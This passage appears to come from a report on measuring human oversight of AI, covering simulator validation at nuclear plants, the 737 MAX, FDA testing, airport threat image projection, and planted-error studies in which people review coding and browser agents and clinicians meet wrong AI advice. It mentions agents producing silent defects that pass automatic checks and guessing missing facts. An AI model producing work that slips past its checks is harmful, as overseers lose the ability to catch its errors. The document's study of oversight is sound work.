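The participants should be licensed operators rather than instructors or engineers, who know the plant but don't run it every day. They should vary in experience, age and qualifications, and some shifts in the trial should have the minimum number of staff. The company must not use its own designers, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews known for performing well. Before the trial, participants receive the same kind of training as plant staff until their performance stops improving, but they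 don't practise the chosen scenarios.

With only a few crews, random assignment could give one crew all the hard scenarios, so testers balance the scenarios and their order by hand. Three crews could take three scenarios in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Each scenario then appears once in each position, so practice and tiredness affect all three about equally.

Even in a good simulator, participants and testers can bias the results. Participants may try harder because someone is watching, or behave as they think the testers want. Testers can give hints without noticing, or judge a performance kindly because they hope the design will pass. Standard instructions and training for the testers reduce these biases. A pilot run with people who will not take part in the main trial can reveal problems in the procedure in time to correct them.

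### Measures and pass marks

The NRC's measures cover how the plant performs, such as whether the reactor's water level stays within limits, and how the crew performs its tasks. Testers record how long each task took, whether it was done correctly, and what the crew left out or did wrong. They also record the effort spent operating the interface, such as finding the right screen. Other measures cover workload, physical factors such as reach and visibility, and situation awareness, which is how closely the crew's understanding of the plant matches its actual condition.

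These measures can give different results. A crew may keep the plant safe while misunderstanding what went wrong, because they made a lucky guess or an automatic system rescued them. The measure of the plant would show a success, while the measure of awareness would show that the next crew might fail. In the call centre, a supervisor could similarly rescue a misplaced caller without realising that the system is misreading other callers too.

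For each measure, the company states whether it decides the result or only helps to explain it. It also states what counts as acceptable and why. The NRC recognises four bases for this judgement, which would look as follows in the call centre:

- **Requirement:** an analysis of heart attacks and ambulance times shows that the supervisor must correct the ranking within 15 minutes.
- **Benchmark:** callers with life-threatening conditions must wait no longer than they did under the centre's previous system.
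- **Norm:** performance must match that of many earlier systems.
- **Expert judgement:** experienced supervisors decide what is good enough.

A company that submits a test plan has to specify the pass/fail measures for each scenario in advance. The NRC does not accept a plan that only promises to work out the method later. Otherwise, a company whose slowest crew took 14 minutes could set the limit at 15 minutes after the trial so that every crew passed.

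A benchmark is attractive because AI deployers often lack the engineering analysis needed to set a requirement, and few AI systems have enough predecessors to establish a norm. The call centre could run the same scenarios with calls answered in order of arrival, and require the AI-assisted centre to do at least as well for the most urgent callers. But this standard would be low if the old system was unsafe.

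### From a few crews to every crew

A company wants to draw a conclusion about all its crews in a real plant, but it has observed only a few crews in a simulator. O'Hara and colleagues divide the argument for this step into four kinds of validity:

| Kind of validity | What has to hold | How a call-centre trial could fail |
|---|---|---|
| System representation | The trial contains the parts of the real system that affect performance | No phones ring and nobody interrupts the supervisor |
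| Performance representation | The measures cover everything that matters | Testers record speed but ignore needless overrides |
| Test design | The procedure does not itself change the result | A tester glances at the misplaced call |
| Statistical conclusion | The data support the claim about the pass mark and about crews outside the sample | Three supervisors pass narrowly, and the centre employs forty |

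A serious failure in any one row undermines the conclusion, even if the trial does well on the others. The NRC also wants a margin of error because real performance may be "slightly more variable" than in the trial. That seems optimistic, because a handful of crews will often include none of the slowest. O'Hara and colleagues want assessors to base the safety case on the trial together with other kinds of evidence that have different weaknesses.

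### The Oak Ridge study

*Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982), a study that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran for the NRC, shows how much crews can vary. The study recorded 24 crews from three electricity companies as they responded to ten failures in a simulated boiling water reactor. The crews, mostly of four people, were on a five-day refresher course and did not know which failures to expect. A computer scanned the switch positions every quarter of a second.

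The researchers measured the time from the first clear sign of trouble, usually an alarm, to the first significant corrective action. They did this to check the N660 draft standard, which set aside 5, 10 or 20 minutes before the first manual action, depending on the class of event. The table compares these allowances with the typical response time (the geometric mean, which a few very slow groups affect less) and the time within which an estimated 95% of groups would respond.

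| Failure | Allowance in the draft standard | Typical response | 95% of groups respond within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater flow controller fails | 5 minutes | 12 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Loss of shutdown cooling | 5 minutes | 7 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Feedwater pump stops | 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Turbine stops | 5 minutes | 17 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Condenser tube leaks | 5 minutes | 75 seconds | 322 seconds |
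| High radioactivity in cooling water | 5 minutes | 112 seconds | 297 seconds |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 5 minutes | 185 seconds | 387 seconds |
| Loss of off-site power | 10 minutes | 12 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Steam relief valve fails | 10 minutes | 89 seconds | 350 seconds |
| Fuel element damage | 20 minutes | 7 seconds | 22 seconds |

The response times fit Krois and Haas's observation that severity made little difference. Operators reacted fastest to fuel damage, the event for which the standard allowed the most time. Beare and colleagues suggest that the clarity of the warning and the ease of the response mattered more. A loss of off-site power starts with a loud bang from the relays and a burst of alarms. When a relief valve fails, someone has to leave the main control board and read a temperature recorder on a back panel. The standard allowed the same time for both events, but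 the 95% figure for the valve failure was more than six times that for the power loss. However, the study included only one event in the most severe class, so its results cannot establish whether severity matters.

The loss of condenser vacuum most resembles the oversight of an AI system. The first sign is a gradual fall in the generator's output, and all but one of the groups acted before an alarm sounded. The researchers therefore timed responses from the fault, so the recorded times include the period before anyone noticed anything. The typical response was the slowest of the ten. No alarm sounds for a misplaced call either, so measuring response times from an alarm would make a supervisor look too fast.

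The groups also left out 33 of the 614 control actions that their procedures specifically required, or 5.4%. A standard handbook of human error gave a general rate of 0.3%. Many of the omissions had minor consequences, and a single forgotten step counted as several errors if it involved several switches. The faster groups did not make more omissions than the slower ones, so there was no sign that they were trading accuracy for speed.

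A quick first action did not guarantee success. When the feedwater controller failed, typical groups responded within 12 seconds, but eight groups could not control the water level in time to prevent an automatic reactor shutdown. A test of oversight should therefore record both when the intervention began and whether it worked.

Several features of the study probably made the operators look faster than they would be at work. They were not in danger, and they expected something to go wrong. For the same feedwater failure, eight groups acted before the alarm, about eight seconds after the fault began, which the researchers attribute to this alertness. Many of the groups were also larger than a normal crew of two or three, and timing stopped when the first member acted. If half of all operators are faster than average, a group of four has a 94% chance (1 − (1/2)⁴) of including at least one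 of them, an advantage that a supervisor working alone does not have.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Both had MCAS, software that lowers the aircraft's nose when a sensor reading indicates that it is too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS does this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. In both accidents, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

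Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake and had tested pilots' responses in a simulator. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser at the speed MCAS would, and for as long. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column become heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it.

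The simulator did not reproduce the false sensor reading or the warnings that came with it. In a real aircraft, the reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Boeing's safety assessment did not examine how such a combination might affect a pilot's choice of procedure.

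Boeing based its assessment on assumptions that included these four:

- Pilots readily recognise a movement they did not command, and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by adjusting the trim.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

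These assumptions were consistent with the requirements and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. They led Boeing to classify the failure as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the requirements for design, procedures and training would be.

Three crews faced the failure in flight, and each responded differently. The first crew, flying a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018, countered several nose-down movements before they noticed a pattern. The captain then disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, and he cut it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely.

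A different crew flew the aircraft's next flight. The airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. MCAS later pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew raised it each time, but only partly after the last few. All 189 people on board died.

The third crew, on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, partly countered the first movement, fully countered the second and then used the cutout switches. But the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight recorder shows brief electric trim movements about 32 seconds before impact, consistent with the switches no longer being in the cutout position. MCAS then activated again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

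The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts and indications affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany such a failure, and that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already called for better methods in 2002.

The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports, and it acknowledged that training and experience also affect how pilots respond. Boeing's test did not simulate the faulty sensor, so it could not have revealed the difficulties the sensor caused pilots. Nobody can know whether test pilots would have struggled with those difficulties or coped, as the first Lion Air crew eventually did.

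The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which, among other things, directed the FAA to make manufacturers use realistic pilot response times when they assess significant changes to an existing design. The FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments for large aircraft in August 2024. Manufacturers still need good trials to find out which response times are realistic.

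### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects manufacturers of many medical devices to run a similar test, called human factors validation. Its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, concentrates on critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if a user performed them wrongly or not at all, such as setting the dose on an infusion pump.

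Participants must represent the people who will use the device, and the manufacturer may use its own employees only in rare cases. Participants use the final design under realistic conditions, which for a hospital pump might include alarms, poor light and interruptions. If real users would receive training, participants are trained too, then wait an hour to several days before the test, because people forget some of what they learn.

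The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so testing a pump for patients, family carers and nurses would require at least 45. The recommendation draws on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, in which random groups of 15 software users found 97% of the known problems on average, and the least successful group found 90%. These results support using 15 participants to find common problems, but not to rule out errors that one user in a thousand would make.

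The FDA sets no pass mark. The manufacturer has to investigate every use error, near miss and difficulty on a critical task, and look for a cause in the device before blaming carelessness. It asks participants what they were trying to do and what misled them. Suppose 14 of 15 nurses set the correct dose and one sets ten times too much. The success rate is 93%, but the more useful finding may be that she could not see the decimal point in dim light. The manufacturer must then decide whether a design change would reduce the risk, and test any change it makes.

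This approach complements the nuclear one, and a trial of AI oversight could use both. A pass mark set in advance prevents a company from explaining away a bad result, and an analysis of each error shows the company what to change.

### Injecting the cause of a failure

The 737 MAX case suggests that testers in any simulator trial should inject the cause of a failure and let all its side effects appear. Boeing tested the stabiliser's movement alone, since one test could seem to cover every possible reason for that movement. This works only if the cause has no other effect on the crew. When the same faulty signal also triggers warnings, the crew has to work out which problem to deal with first, and a test of the movement alone leaves that out.

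To apply the rule, testers trace where a faulty input goes and list everything it could change on the overseer's screens, in the room and on the phone. They then introduce the fault as early in the chain as possible, preferably into a copy of the real software, and check in a pilot run that the listed side effects occur. They cannot do this for every cause, so it makes sense to start with the causes that could do the most harm and those that affect the most other equipment.

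Simpler tests are still useful. If supervisors miss a misplaced call when nothing else is happening, there is little point in paying for a realistic trial before improving the screen. Passing the simple test is much less informative, because supervisors might still miss the call on a difficult evening.

For the emergency call centre, a poor scenario might look like this:

Six callers are waiting, and a tester moves a call about a heart attack from the top of the supervisor's queue to the bottom. The other rankings are correct, and the supervisor knows that the test is about ranking errors. She passes if she moves the call back to the top.

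A good scenario starts with the fault:

> It is nine in the evening, six hours into the supervisor's shift. A fault in the phone network starts to drop fragments of speech. Testers play recorded calls through the fault into a copy of the centre's ranking software. A woman says her husband has pain in his chest and arm, but the word "chest" is missing from the transcript, and the software ranks the call as a minor arm injury. The fault also garbles several addresses, sets off a line-quality warning and increases flagged rankings from 24 to 40 an hour. Two call-takers ask the supervisor to help them find the missing addresses.

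The testers decide in advance that the supervisor passes if she moves the woman's call to the top within 15 minutes of its arrival and switches off the ranking within 20 minutes of the start of the fault. They also record needless overrides and ask her at the end what she thinks went wrong. They repeat the scenario with new and experienced supervisors on day and night shifts, and run some sessions without a fault so that supervisors don't learn to expect one.

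The side effects could make the supervisor's task harder or easier. The missing addresses may occupy her until it is too late, or the line-quality warning may lead her to doubt the transcripts and check the low-ranked calls. If testers move the call by hand instead, she sees neither of these effects. If she misses the call in the realistic version, testers can ask her why, as the FDA's guidance recommends. They might learn that the warning covered the bottom of the queue on her screen, which the centre could fix without retraining anyone.

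## Planted errors as a measure of human oversight

People in a simulator expect something to go wrong. Testers can largely avoid this problem by planting errors in ordinary work, where the overseer can't tell which items are tests. Airports have done this for many years, and their records show how many planted errors are needed for a fair score and how well that score predicts performance on real threats.

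### Threat image projection

Airport security officers, known as screeners, search X-ray images of luggage for bombs, guns and knives. These are so rare that counting how many a screener finds would reveal almost nothing about her ability. Threat image projection (TIP) addresses this by adding a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image, because it could still contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.

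TIP typically affects 1 to 4% of bags. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also attach rewards or penalties to the score. A score with these consequences should be reliable and valid. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined both in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), using four years of cabin baggage records from one European airport. The records covered 1,199,838 projections and 728 screeners, with a fictional weapon in 2.9% of the bags.

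### How many planted errors a score needs

A screener's score depends partly on luck, because a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is much harder to spot than a gun in a nearly empty tray. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. To estimate it, Buser and colleagues randomly split each screener's projections into two halves, calculated a hit rate for each half, and measured how closely the two sets agreed. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

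Reliability increased with the number of projections, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the existing test, k is how many times longer the new test is, and r₂ is the reliability of the new test. At this airport, about 100 projections gave a reliability of 0.7. Rearranging the formula shows how much longer the test must be to reach 0.8:

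k = r₂(1 − r₁) / (r₁(1 − r₂)) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 1.71

A score therefore needs about 171 projections to reach a reliability of 0.8 and 386 to reach 0.9. If 2.9% of bags show a fictional weapon, a screener has to inspect about 3,450 bags to see 100 projections.

| Reliability | Suitable use | Projections, by the formula | Bags inspected | Projections needed in different half-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
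| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 100 | 3,450 | 93 to 189 |
| 0.8 | Decisions about one person, such as retraining | 171 | 5,900 | 159 to 324 |
| 0.9 | The ideal for such decisions | 386 | 13,300 | 357 to 728 |

The last column shows that the airport's test became less informative over time. In the later half-years the average hit rate reached about 90%, so most screeners scored near the maximum and their scores differed less. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 in the final half-year would have taken 728 projections per screener, more than any screener saw. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons or may have learned to recognise the stored images, but the data do not show which. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

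These numbers apply to judging individual screeners. Testing a governance mechanism can take far fewer planted errors per person, because it measures the hit rate of the whole organisation. Suppose the city's emergency call centre plants 20 misplaced calls with each of its 40 supervisors, and they catch 80% of the 800. The margin of error for the centre's hit rate would be about 3 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because calls reviewed by the same supervisor are not independent. By comparison, one supervisor who catches 80 out of 100 planted calls could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

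### Whether the scores predict real detection

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people working for its quality control team tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results with each screener's TIP hit rate in the surrounding months. Their paper gives the number of covert tests as 1,184 in two places and 1,194 in another. The lower figure is almost certainly right for this analysis, since the paper also reports 468 screeners with an average of 2.53 tests each, which makes 1,184. (The paper's breakdown by type of item adds up to 1,483, so that breakdown is best ignored.)

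Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests. After adjusting for test difficulty, item type and checkpoint, a screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had 1.46 times the odds of catching an item, which corresponds to a catch rate of about 85% instead of 79%. TIP scores therefore modestly predict who will find a weapon. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues, which Buser and colleagues discuss, found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

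Screeners caught a larger share of the projections than of the real items, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons. One likely reason is that some projections look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projections from an airport's records and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. For example, a weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. These problems affected 8% of projections onto bags and 65% of those onto loose items in trays.

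A screener who learns to spot such flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. TIP scores still predicted the results of covert tests, even though some of the images probably looked artificial. Errors that look artificial therefore make the hit rate unreliable, but may still allow comparisons between people or over time. AI testers could avoid many such errors by reusing mistakes that a system has actually made, instead of changing words in a transcript at random.

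### Hit rates, false alarms and sensitivity

Buser and colleagues could not calculate false-alarm rates. The TIP system recorded only how many bags without projections each screener rejected, and many of those bags broke ordinary rules, such as those on liquids. A screener could therefore have improved her score by rejecting more bags, and the researchers could not have detected this from the records.

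Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of how well someone can tell faulty items from sound ones. This is the sensitivity index, d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone who flags the same proportion of faulty items as of sound ones has a d′ of 0, whether that proportion is high or low.

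The supervisor who caught 8 of 10 misplaced calls and needlessly moved 22 of 190 sound ones has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.20), or about 2.0. Suppose a colleague moves almost every call, including 98% of the misplaced ones and 95% of the sound ones. Her d′ is 2.05 − 1.64, or about 0.4. Although she has the highest hit rate in the centre, she can barely tell misplaced calls from sound ones.

A third supervisor moves a call only when she is nearly certain. She catches 50% of the misplaced calls and needlessly moves 2% of the others. Her d′ is 0 − (−2.05), or about 2.1. She tells calls apart as well as the first supervisor, but she misses half of the heart attacks because she demands more evidence before she acts. The centre could probably help her by explaining that a needless move does much less harm than a missed heart attack. The colleague who moves everything needs better information or more training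 instead. Testers should report d′ alongside the two rates, since none of the three figures is enough on its own.

### The effect of rarity

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, largely because they become more reluctant to flag anything. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labelled blocks of images with different shares of positive cases. As positive cases became more common, people missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms.

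Combining the judgements of several people usually reduced both kinds of error. However, when only 10% of the images were positive, the group missed more of them than individuals did. This happens when most people miss a case and outvote those who saw it. If three independent reviewers each have a 40% chance of catching an error, a majority of them will catch it only 35% of the time. If one flag is enough, they will catch it 78% of the time, but a false-alarm rate of 5% per reviewer becomes 14% for the group. An organisation that adds reviewers should therefore decide how many flags it takes to stop an item.

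One objection to planted errors is that they make faults less rare and so make people more vigilant. If the call-ranking system misplaces one call in 200 and testers plant errors at a rate of 3%, the supervisor meets errors about seven times as often as before. Her hit rate will probably be higher than it would be without the test.

At airports this is part of the purpose, since TIP keeps screeners used to finding weapons. Because it runs all year, the score reflects their normal working conditions. The objection is much stronger against a temporary test. If a centre plants errors for only a month, the vigilance it measures may disappear when the test ends. The centre should either keep the programme running or plant errors at different rates, such as 1% for some teams and 3% for others, to see whether the hit rate falls as errors become rarer.

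### People overseeing AI agents

In experiments on AI oversight, researchers often plant errors at much higher rates than an airport would. For example, *Looks Fine to Me*, a controlled study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and had them oversee a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that caused the automatic checks to fail in two, and produced silent defects, errors that passed the checks, in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

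Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far participants got in each task:

| Step | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
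| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest loss came between the first and second steps. In one task, the agent ignored refunds when calculating a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. An organisation that counts its reviewers' checks would have recorded most of these failures as diligent work.

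Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates varied even more with the choice of defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Whoever chooses the planted errors can therefore largely determine the hit rate, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to the system's supplier.

A recent failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, telling overseers that they have just seen a planted error will improve their performance on the next item, so testers should not plant two in quick succession.

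*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each at Microsoft Research, in which participants oversaw an agent that uses a web browser. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none found the correct answer.

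In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published percentages are enough to estimate d′. Participants who used the checklist rejected none of the 12 correct answers, and z(0) is minus infinity, so the calculation uses a standard correction that adds half an answer to each count and one to each total.

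| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 1 of 12 | 0.9 |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 | 2 of 12 | 0.9 |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 | 0 of 12 | 2.1 |

The d′ values suggest that people told right from wrong as well with the flowchart as with the text with links, and that the text had a higher hit rate because people were slightly more suspicious with it. These figures are rough, because each summary came with different tasks and the researchers sometimes accepted "insufficient information" as the right response.

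The third study tested a new interface, based on the checklist, against the existing one. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the difference in accuracy comes entirely from two correct answers that they rejected with the old one. Participants caught errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. An organisation that asked its staff which interface they trusted more could easily have chosen one that didn't help them catch more errors.

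### Outputs with no agreed right answer

The Microsoft studies also show a problem with scoring. One participant asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, received five of the six, noticed the omission and decided that five was probably enough. Aquarium ticket prices varied by day, and participants disagreed about which to use. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's standards of correctness were partly subjective and changed as they watched the agent work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes the related point that long texts and code often have no single correct version to check against.

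Testers can plant only errors that any competent person would reject, such as a balance that ignores refunds, an invented citation or a heart attack ranked below a sprained wrist. Good overseers must catch most of these errors, but catching them is weak evidence of how they handle doubtful cases. To test those, testers could give the same output to several overseers separately and measure how often they agree. Wide disagreement would show that the result depends on who is on duty, even if nobody can say who is right.

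### Clinicians given faulty advice

Medicine often has a clearer right answer, and researchers there have tested how people respond to wrong AI advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

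*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a randomised study of treatment decisions for acute respiratory failure. In the study, 125 clinicians saw an AI system's inaccurate predictions, while for another 134 the system withheld them. Clinicians working without AI chose the right treatment 62% of the time, and they did significantly worse when they saw the wrong predictions. Withholding these predictions reduced the harm overall, but clinicians then became more likely to undertreat patients who needed help. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A supervisor could make the same mistake about calls that the ranking system does not flag, so the centre should plant errors among those calls too.

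The way a system presents wrong advice also affects whether people reject it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and with a language model's advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. They did so 92% of the time when the wrong advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. A test that planted only errors without citations would have greatly overestimated how often these physicians reject wrong advice.

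Some apparent automation bias is due to the difficulty of the case. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The errors were the AI's own rather than planted, and they affected 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses (2.3%). The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 cases, a hit rate of 22%, and agreed with the wrong AI in 93. In 81 of those 93 cases, the pathologist's diagnosis was also wrong without AI. In only 12 had the pathologist been right alone and then adopted the AI's mistake, so a tester who blamed the low hit rate on automation bias would overstate the bias.

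Testers therefore need to know how people perform on the same cases unaided. The physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of complex cases without AI advice. Planting wrong advice in cases like these would test medical knowledge as much as oversight. A change to the screen might help people who know the right answer but give it up, but if they never knew it, the organisation needs different overseers or a second source of information.

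These percentages can't simply be applied to an emergency call centre. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. A centre that wants to know whether its supervisors resist the bias therefore has to test them at their own desks.

### Planting errors in the emergency-call system

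The call centre could copy most of the airport programme's design, but its supervisors' attention matters more to the people waiting. Testers must never lower a real caller's rank to create an error. They should use old calls that the system ranked too low and that hospital records later showed to be urgent. Two emergency doctors separately rank each recording without knowing the outcome, and testers keep only the calls on which the doctors agree. Actors re-record the calls to protect the callers' privacy.

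Before the programme starts, a few supervisors who will not be scored try to tell the re-recorded calls from real ones. Their d′ should be close to zero. If it is much higher, the recordings probably contain a clue, such as unusually clear sound, and testers have to remove it.

A planted call appears only on the supervisor's screen. The software that assigns callers to call-takers never receives it, so real callers keep their places in the queue and no ambulance goes out. When the supervisor moves the call to the top, it disappears, and a short message tells her it was a test and asks her to check the queue again. If she hasn't moved it after 15 minutes, the software removes it and records a miss.

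When a supervisor moves a real call, no message appears. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional weapon. A supervisor who infers from the missing message that a call is not a test could similarly feel reassured about the caller.

Planted calls take time to review, even though they exist only on a screen. Suppose 24 real calls an hour reach the supervisor and testers add enough planted ones to make up 2.9% of the total, which is about six per eight-hour shift. By the formula for a single reviewer, the share of calls that take longer than 15 minutes to clear rises from 22% to 27%. That is too much added delay for a test. The centre should add a second supervisor whenever the programme is running, and the software should withdraw planted calls and add no more when the queue exceeds a set length or a major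 incident begins. The programme therefore cannot measure performance on the worst nights, which the centre has to study in a simulator.

Doctors estimate the false-alarm rate by reviewing a random sample of real calls, both those the supervisors moved and those they left alone. In separate sessions away from the live queue, supervisors also rank some of the old calls without seeing the system's ranking, which shows how many they would have got wrong without it. Testers record the hour of the shift for each planted call to check whether real supervisors tire as quickly as the simulated reviewer in Turan's model.

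Supervisors should know that the programme exists and what the centre will do with the results. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), overseers had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Planted calls could relieve some of that frustration by giving supervisors regular feedback, but they could also feel like traps, especially if a single miss led to a reprimand.

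At six planted calls per shift, the centre would need about 30 shifts to reach 171, the number that gave a reliability of 0.8 at the airport, and it should not use an individual's score against her before then. The figure of 171 is a guess for the centre until it has calculated reliability from its own data, because its supervisors may differ from one another more or less than the screeners did. Pooled results would come much sooner, since 40 supervisors would complete the first 800 planted calls in three or four shifts each. If the supervisors missed a third of the heart attacks in those calls, the centre could start changing the screen straight away.

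The centre can check whether the scores are valid without having anyone make fake emergency calls. Hospital records will eventually reveal some real calls that the system misplaced, and testers can compare how often supervisors with high and low scores caught them. Real misplaced calls are rare, so this may take years. A centre with few of them could pool data with others that use the same system.

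## Emergency drills and tabletop exercises

Planted errors can show whether a supervisor notices a misplaced call. A fault that affects many callers also requires a response from call-takers, an engineer at the supplier and city officials. Organisations test this kind of joint response with exercises.

The US government's exercise guidance, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, separates discussion-based exercises, such as tabletop exercises, from operations-based ones. Operations-based exercises range from a drill of one task, such as evacuating a building, to a full-scale exercise with real crews and vehicles.

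A tabletop exercise tests whether people understand the plan and agree on who has authority. A drill also tests speed, tools and contacts, because people have to carry out the plan. Suppose a facilitator in a tabletop exercise asks the call centre's managers who may switch off the ranking at night. If the duty supervisor thinks she may and the operations director thinks only he may, they have found a serious problem within minutes. If they agree that she may, she only has to say she would switch it off, and the exercise moves on. In a drill she has to do it, and may discover that the setting needs an administrator account she last used in training.

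It usually makes sense to hold the tabletop exercise before the drill, because the centre learns little from timing people as they follow a plan that doesn't establish who decides.

### Timed exercises at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants regularly rehearse their response to a radiological emergency. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors evaluate the plant's performance, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates the response outside the plant. Most plants hold many more drills than the rules require.

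The NRC concentrates on three actions, each with a time limit of 15 minutes:

- **Classification:** the crew declares the level of emergency, from an "unusual event" up to a "general emergency", within 15 minutes of the plant's instruments showing that it has reached the threshold for that level.
- **Notification:** the plant contacts the first responsible state or local agency within 15 minutes of the declaration.
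- **Protective action recommendation:** the plant advises the authorities whether people nearby should evacuate or stay indoors, within 15 minutes of having the necessary data.

The crew has 15 minutes to classify an emergency, starting when the information is available in the control room, even if they don't notice it right away. They may not use that time to try to repair the plant and avoid declaring an emergency. They can decide this quickly because the company set the thresholds in advance, such as a particular radiation reading.

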